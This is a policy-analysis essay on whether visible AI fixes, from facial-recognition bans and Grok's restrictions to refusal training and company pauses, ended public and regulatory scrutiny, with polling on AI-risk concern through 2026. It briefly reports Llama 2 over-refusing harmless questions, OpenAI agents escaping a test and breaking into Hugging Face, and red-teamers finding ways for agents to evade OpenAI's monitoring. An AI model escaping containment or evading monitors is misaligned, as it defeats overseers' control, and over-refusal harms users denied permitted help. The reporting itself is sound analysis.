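SB 53 also includes rules that companies had not promised the White House to follow, such as protections for employees who report dangers and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These additions suggest that legislators were not only copying the companies' commitments.

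The promises may have made a mild law more likely and a strict one less likely. That pattern could reconcile the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues with those by Dana and Nadler. SB 1047 would have created new liability for harm, whereas SB 53 creates none and mainly requires companies to write, publish and follow their own rules. Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 suggest that it would have failed even without the promises, in which case SB 53 was a gain. If the promises did prevent SB 1047 from becoming law, Californians got a weaker law and got it a year later.

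The laws also leave out the promise to pause, which would be the hardest for companies to keep. A company can publish a framework without delaying a release, but if it pauses, it could lose its lead over competitors. None of the three states gives officials a general power to stop a release when its risks are too high.

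## AI bans, refusal policies and product fixes

Many visible AI fixes are narrow. A city may ban one use, a company may correct one fault, or a developer may train a model to decline certain requests. These fixes are easier to judge than companies' general safety pledges, which cover a whole technology, because outsiders can later check the one thing that was supposed to change.

### City bans on facial recognition

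In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people in arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to stop its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*).

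San Francisco's ordinance forbade city departments to use facial recognition or "any information obtained from" it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Private companies could still use the technology. The city also built in later checks, which EPIC's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition* (2019) lists as surveillance impact reports, annual audits and reviews by the city controller.

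Other cities copied the ban, and some police forces found ways around it. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found police who thought they could still use the technology. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported, based on police documents, that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco police had done this at least five times since 2019 without a match, and Austin police at least 13 times since 2020, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*.

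The ban may have worked fairly well in San Francisco, since five fruitless searches in five years is few for a large police force, but that figure includes only documented requests. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* quotes the city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, complaining that "Police are using it but not saying they are using it". The ordinance seems to cover searches requested from other agencies, so the weakness was in its enforcement rather than its wording.

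Several places also openly loosened their rules. San Francisco amended its ordinance within months because the ban covered city employees' iPhones, which unlock by facial recognition. In March 2024 its voters passed a measure that lets police fly drones equipped with facial recognition, according to SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF’s Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024). Virginia effectively banned local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed it again in 2022 if the software scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests. New Orleans lifted its 2020 ban for violent crime cases in 2022, when politicians were under pressure over rising crime.

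None of this suggests that people believed a ban had settled the matter. Supporters of the technology wanted the bans lifted, and in some places they got their way. In New Orleans, the dispute continued after the rules were loosened. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that police there had been receiving live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras, which even the new rules did not permit. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

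Scrutiny also continued elsewhere. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that in 2026 the ACLU filed two lawsuits over wrongful arrests, in Maryland and Florida, and that members of Congress reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition technology. In November 2026 San Diego's council voted to remove its licence-plate cameras, a different technology that raises similar worries, after several members changed their minds. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, link the vote to concerns about privacy and police abuse.

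### Three companies stop selling to the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted sales of facial recognition within four days of one another. IBM dropped its general-purpose products. Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress had passed a law on it.

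These promises did not cover most of the market. Police mainly bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the web. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 reporters found that the company had signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM said the system was not the mass surveillance it had ruled out.

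The moratoria were narrow, since most suppliers stayed out. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, this kind of narrow action hardly reduced support for strict rules. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write such rules. Congress didn't, and the moratorium bill of 2026 is a later attempt to supply some of them. It's hard to blame the companies for this, because Congress had passed no such law before June 2020 either, and it has failed to legislate on many technologies whose makers promised nothing.

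### Election deepfakes

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Lawmakers first worried mostly about elections. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to influence the result. California banned knowingly deceptive recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election. Facebook announced its own ban in January 2020.

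Much of the alarm had come from a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, slowed down to make her sound drunk. Facebook's new rule did not cover it because the rule applied only to videos in which AI made people appear to say things they had not said, and slowing a recording does not require AI.

The election measures also missed most deepfakes. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and nearly all of those showed women who had not consented. California did pass a second law in 2019 that let victims sue, and Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover deepfakes. But the United States had no federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes until the Take It Down Act of May 2025.

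The record doesn't really support reading the six-year gap as a sign that scrutiny ended too early. About twenty states had passed election deepfake laws by the autumn of 2024, so legislators kept returning to the subject, though often to the part that threatened politicians. A federal judge struck down a newer and broader California law on political deepfakes in 2025. The early rules addressed a smaller danger than the one already hurting people, a failure of priorities that could have happened without anybody feeling reassured.

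### Grok after the restrictions

Grok's sexualised images made that neglected danger widely visible. X gave all users an image-editing feature in December 2025. At the peak in early January, people used it thousands of times an hour to digitally undress others in public posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

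X's main restrictions came on 14 January. The company said they also applied to paying subscribers, DW reported. An earlier measure had stopped only people who did not pay, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

Reuters reporters began testing Grok the same day. In 31 of the 45 cases where it complied in the first round, they had told it that the person in the picture was especially vulnerable. According to the Irish Examiner, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined the same or nearly the same requests, so declining was clearly possible. Grok complied with 82% of the requests in mid-January and 67% in late January. With so few tests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. X would not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

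Other outsiders kept investigating Grok. In January a think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content in its sample showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). In June *Wired* found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (IBTimes UK (2026), in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). Some disappeared after *Wired* asked about them. At about the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner said there was no evidence yet that the new limits worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

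Victims and state governments went to court. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued over images that abusers had made from school photographs (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). On 23 November, ten months after the restrictions, Oregon and Virginia sued Elon Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. In its complaint, Virginia called the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", OPB reported.

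### Where regulators could not look

Ofcom had opened its investigation two days before the restrictions. In February it announced an audit in which its researchers would use their own accounts to test X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert. In September Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

But British law limited what Ofcom could examine. Ofcom can investigate X because users share content there. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that. Much of the residual risk lay in private use, where Ofcom had the least power whether or not anyone felt reassured.

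Ofcom did stop one part of its investigation after a fix. It found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that their owners were adults, and X changed its age checks at once. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) records that Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had complied. This is the closest the Grok case comes to a company's fix ending scrutiny, but the resemblance is limited. The fault was unrelated to the Grok reports, Ofcom kept investigating illegal content, including child abuse images, and it reserved the right to resume the assessment. A regulator with limited staff may sensibly pursue the worse problem first, but Ofcom won't know what a full assessment would have found unless it resumes this one.

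### A stronger rule in the same law as a delay

The scandal led the European Union to go further than X. Negotiators agreed in May to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, following global outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban covers both apps built for this purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

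The same law gives companies up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) shows that the ban cannot have caused the delay, because the Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, before Grok's image-editing feature reached all users. But the ban might have made the delay easier to defend. The European Commission's press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), presents the two together, and a ban on nudification tools is much easier to explain than a change to compliance deadlines. No one appears to have measured whether the ban drew attention away from the delay.

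Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new provision and would rather the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, which already required X to assess such risks. If the Commission's investigation ends with few results, the ban could become a visible fix that hides weak enforcement.

### An audit that named companies

Bans restrict a use, while other fixes correct a measured fault. The best example of such a fix began with a test of software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

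Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
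| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The average error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 30% to under 8% at the three companies that *Gender Shades* named in 2018. At Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, the average was 27%, about where the first three had started. Both companies could have read the paper, but publishing a fault apparently has the most effect on the companies it names.

Amazon and Kairos have no earlier figures, so they may have improved too, from an even worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, and could have worked on those in particular. IBM had already announced that its new version misjudged only about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in its own test on similar pictures, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Although the two tests used different settings, anybody who had read only IBM's announcement would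 have thought the fix far more complete than the second audit suggested.

The fix covered only gender classification, but police use facial recognition to identify people. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a much larger test of identification, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times as likely to wrongly match two different people if they were Asian or African American as if they were white. The audit also did not address whether police should use facial recognition that works well, and Virginia's accuracy threshold shows how better scores can help to lift a ban.

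Scrutiny still grew after the audits. In April 2019, after Amazon disputed the second audit, dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter defending it and asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon's moratorium came fourteen months later. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew the feature that guessed a person's gender, although by then it scored well on the original test.

### The label Google removed

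In June 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts pictures automatically, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, promised to work on the problem, and stopped the app from using the label.

In 2018 *Wired* gave Google Photos more than 40,000 pictures, many of them of animals. The app found pandas and poodles easily but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was still blocking those words. A search for "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men, so the app's trouble with race extended beyond one label. When *The New York Times* tested Google Photos in 2023, eight years after the scandal, it still did not find gorillas, and neither did Apple's equivalent.

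The block prevented a repeat of the insult, and Google told the *Times* that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. That is a defensible choice for a photo album, where a missing label matters very little to most users, though it matters more to a blind user. But the block did not show whether the software had become any better at recognizing Black people.

The block removed the evidence testers would need to tell whether the underlying fault had been fixed. After an ordinary repair, they can try the same pictures again and count the mistakes, as Raji and Buolamwini did. If the software can no longer give the answer at all, the test will find no mistakes even if the fault remains. In 2021 Facebook asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about Primates". The company apologised and switched the feature off.

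### How a model learns to refuse

A refusal policy is closer to Google's block than to a repair, because it changes what a model says more than what it knows. Developers usually train a model to refuse in stages:

1. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. At this point it will continue a dangerous request much as it would a recipe.
2. Trainers show it example requests with good replies. Some of the replies decline and explain why. Others answer harmless questions helpfully, so that the model doesn't simply learn to say no.
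3. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate model learns from judges' choices between pairs of replies to give every reply a score *r*, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies with higher scores.
4. Many companies add filters outside the model, which check requests and replies and can block either.

The scoring in the third stage commonly rests on a simple formula. The chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is taken to be

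P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If a refusal scores two points more than a compliant answer, the formula predicts that judges will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The formula has no term for danger. The model learns which replies judges preferred for the requests in its training, and developers hope it will extend the pattern correctly to requests nobody thought of.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests often misjudges new ones. For *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, flatly refused 38% of them. It had learned to react to alarming words as well as alarming purposes. Outsiders have more trouble noticing the opposite mistake, when a model answers a harmful request that sounds ordinary.

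This makes a refusal very easy to show but a poor basis for conclusions. Anyone can type in a shocking request and record the reply, and a company leader can do it in a meeting. Refusals are about the most legible kind of safety, in Dai's sense, but each recorded reply shows only how the model handled one request.

Even careful testing can miss many failures. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so a clean result can't rule out lower failure rates with 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a failure, *p* could still be about 1%. If users send a million harmful requests a year, about 10,000 could succeed. The calculation also assumes that the testers' requests resemble the users', which they may not.

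OpenAI published some evidence of the problems that remained after it changed how ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls and retrained the model to direct people to support and refuse to give harmful help. In October, it reported that the new version behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations, up from 77%. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. The 9% failure rate can't be applied directly to these users, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. But the figures made it hard for readers to think the problem was solved, and seven more lawsuits followed within weeks.

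### Character.AI shuts out minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many teenagers formed strong attachments to them. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Character.AI responded by adding notices that pointed users to a crisis line, and later a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. More families still sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida case to proceed. That September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children.

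On 29 October 2025 the company went much further and announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day. Under-18s could still make videos and stories. The company would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and ask some for proof.

The limit did not change adults' use, and it depended on the age checks. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the limit but said the company had not explained how it would check ages or addressed how suddenly losing a companion would affect teenagers. The limit also did not apply to other chatbots. Two weeks after it took effect, the Pew Research Center published a survey, conducted that autumn, in which 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI and 59% said they used ChatGPT.

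Regulators and lawmakers still treated the matter as open. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, six weeks after the limit took effect. California's law on companion chatbots, which the governor had signed before the company's announcement, came into force the same month. The day before the announcement, U.S. senators from both parties had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, so the company was probably responding partly to the prospect of legislation. That fits Maxwell and colleagues' account of self-regulation, but in this case the threat of legislation remained after the company introduced the limit.

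Settlements may have reduced scrutiny in the courts more than the age limit did. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle the Florida case and several others. The families had good reason to accept, but a trial would have put internal documents and sworn testimony before the public, which a settlement generally does not do.

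### Which cases closed early

| Case | Did scrutiny end early? | Who kept it open |
|---|---|---|
| City bans on facial recognition | No, though some cities loosened the bans | Reporters, plaintiffs, legislators |
| Company sales moratoria | No clear sign of it | Reporters, legislators |
| Election deepfake rules | No, but they missed most deepfakes | Legislators, researchers |
| Grok | No, apart from one set-aside part of Ofcom's case | Reporters, regulators, plaintiffs |
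| Gender Shades | No | Auditors, other researchers |
| Google Photos | Largely, between occasional tests | Reporters |
| ChatGPT and suicide | No | Plaintiffs, regulators |
| Character.AI | No, though settlements ended some cases | Plaintiffs, regulators |

Like the four histories of earlier technologies, these are famous cases, so the one-in-eight figure doesn't show how often scrutiny ends early. The differences between the cases are more useful. Grok and the face-analysis products kept giving answers that an outsider with an account and a few dozen pictures could mark right or wrong. Character.AI's limit and the police bans were harder to test from outside, but some people had personal reasons to persist, such as bereaved parents and people whom police had wrongly arrested. Google Photos' block left outsiders no answers to check, and being unable to search an album for gorillas harmed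 hardly anyone.

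## Attention to AI risk and concern about it, 2018 to 2026

A few reporters or bereaved parents can keep one case open after everyone else has stopped paying attention. Counts of news articles, searches and legislative debates give some idea of how much attention everyone else was paying, and polls measure how worried they were. No single series runs from 2018 to 2026, so covering the whole period requires several series that measure different things.

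### The rise of spring 2023

News coverage of AI had risen and fallen once before ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that Nguyen and Hekman studied 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets and found that coverage declined after 2018. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a related study by Nguyen in which mentions of risk also fell in 2020 and 2021. The decline followed a visible fix, Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI weapons, but the pledge covered only one company's work, and by 2020 the pandemic was pushing many other subjects out of the news.

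OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of that date. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. (The paper's abstract calls this a tenfold rise, but 842 is a little over six times 132.)

The share of articles containing language about danger, such as warnings and risks, rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after it. The number of these articles rose from about 50 to about 377 a month, mostly because AI coverage as a whole grew, but the tone changed too. Two coders read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and found that the share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds.

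Human extinction from AI became a prominent subject in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known researchers, left Google in May to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May many researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. Google searches about existential risk rose in the same months.

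The debate was different in Sweden, where Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. From 2022, the writers emphasized near-term risks more than before. Academics wrote 31 pieces and politicians only 14.

### When talk of catastrophe faded

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's March 2026 podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* suggests in its introduction that people simply moved on and started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. Techdirt's *2024* offers another explanation, that campaigners took the alarm of 2023 too far and provoked a backlash. Neither explanation involves people believing that companies or governments had fixed the problem.

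The evidence for this quieter period is mostly commentary, because the available counts cover AI in general rather than AI catastrophe. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that coverage peaked in October 2024 and January 2025 and had gradually declined by mid-2025. AI was still a big story, but the tone of the headlines was mostly neutral to positive.

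Search data from these years may not reliably measure public interest. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. Public interest rarely rises and falls so abruptly, so the jump may reflect how Google counted searches or who was making them.

Legislators talked about AI more during these years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. Stanford HAI also reported that the number of AI laws in American states went from one in 2016 to 49 by 2023 and 131 in 2024. State bills aimed at private companies' use of AI rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals.

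Counts of mentions in legislatures show that legislators were still discussing AI when commentators thought the public had dropped the subject. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that legislative activity was still growing at every level, even though American federal policy had shifted towards deregulation. A mention isn't necessarily scrutiny, however, since a speech praising a new AI research centre counts as much as a hostile question.

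### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Forlini (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September.

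Others had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Coxon's post with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. A view means only that X showed somebody the post, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

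Lichtenberg thought the public was readier to listen because many people had already turned against data centers, which they blamed for higher electricity bills. Polls had first shown majority opposition in February and March 2026. He also suggested an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he was right.

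Polls taken in the following weeks found high levels of concern among American adults:

- In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say too fast, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.
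- In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for. The questions differed, but in every survey more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In the latest, from October, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

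### Concern changed much less than attention

These levels don't show what the surge did, because Americans were already worried. In a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, during the quieter period, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Only questions that pollsters have asked more than once can show a change:

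| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (August 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
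| YouGov: conservatives concerned that AI could end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

Pew's series covers the quieter period best. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and was then 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Concern rose with attention in early 2023 but did not fall when talk of catastrophe faded. Roser notes that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, which does not affect the later figures.

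In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. This drop is the best sign that concern eased during the quieter period. But people also became more familiar with AI over those years, so they may have worried less because they found it useful. By 2026 the share was higher than in past years, and people had also become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*.

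The surge of September 2026 seems to have changed opinion very little. Quinnipiac's result was almost the same as in March. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be chance, since two samples of about 1,300 people can easily differ by nearly four points. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a large rise in worry among liberals, but over three years, and almost no change among conservatives. A visible fix that reassured the public should have lowered concern in at least one of the two groups.

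As with pollution in the 1970s, many people called the danger of AI serious when asked but seldom raised it themselves. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, 29% of Americans named the government as the country's most important problem and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. In Seismic Foundation research reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that April, the public ranked existential risk lowest even among worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

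### The first three fixes, by date

In 2023, attention to AI risk probably started to fall before the White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments on 21 July, so this visible fix probably did not start the decline. The announcement came more than seven weeks after the extinction statement, and most of a sudden surge of attention usually fades within that time, regardless of the response. Pew's 2023 survey began ten days after the announcement and still found concern 14 points higher than the previous December. Concern might have been even higher in June, but there is no Pew survey from that month for comparison.

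In early November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes. About two weeks later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. News coverage of AI increased, but much of it was about who would run OpenAI. News outlets were also covering the war in Gaza heavily. If discussion of AI catastrophe declined that month, these other stories explain the decline at least as well as reassurance from the summit and the institutes does.

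The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came within days of Leike's resignation, so the public learned of a warning and a visible fix at almost the same time. The headline study starts too late to show what happened that June and July, but it shows coverage of AI peaking in October. California's legislature was also debating SB 1047 that summer, which gave reporters a dispute over safety to write about. Legislators around the world mentioned AI more often in 2024 than in 2023.

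The dates therefore don't support the idea that these three measures calmed the public. They don't rule it out either, because a fix could speed up a decline in attention that had already begun, and annual counts are too coarse to show that.

### August to December 2026

The autumn of 2026 is a closer test, because companies introduced several visible measures within a few months and pollsters were asking about AI often. The alarm had begun in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main measures were:

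- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).
- From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also described new rules, including a written safety argument and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.
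- On 15 October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.
- In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.
- On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

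OpenAI's first pause did not satisfy the public. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a poll taken about a month later, in which 73% of respondents thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. But Coxon resigned between the pause and the poll, and his warning could have offset any reassurance the pause gave.

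Later polls are less useful as a test. AP-NORC interviewed people during OpenAI's second pause, but many of them may not have known about it. The last of the five surveys that Roser compared ended on 13 October, before Anthropic announced METR's access, so none of the five could measure how people responded to the outside evaluators or the training delay.

Politicians and officials kept up pressure on AI companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Casar later called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress (Reason, November 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). On 16 November, three months after the first pause, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California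 sues OpenAI*). In early December, days after Anthropic announced its delay, Sanders again called for a pause and a ban.

Anthropic's own bill also met resistance. After Politico published the confidential text, which the company had been circulating in Congress, safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already there. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the company promised to rewrite wording that would have overridden some state laws. A company offering a mild law to avoid a strict one would fit Maxwell and colleagues' model, but here the advocates it needed to satisfy noticed that its bill was weaker.

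On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Withdrawing a visible fix had given critics an argument for watching the company more closely.

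In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anyone who assumed a postponement of six weeks would therefore overestimate it by a factor of 14 to 21. The estimate does not account for the security and alignment work that Amodei said the company would do during the delay, which could reduce the risk further.

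Outside access led to more scrutiny in at least one case. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that they found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. If OpenAI had announced the system without letting anyone test it, outsiders could have believed that it covered far more than it did.

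### How distrust limits reassurance

A company's promise can reassure people only if they believe it, and 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge.

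This may be why opinion changed so little after the companies' announcements. It also makes any reassurance hard to detect. If an announcement reassured one in ten of the 24% of people who have at least some trust in AI company leaders, and nobody else, overall concern would fall by 2.4 percentage points. Two polls of about 1,300 people each would probably miss a change smaller than five points.

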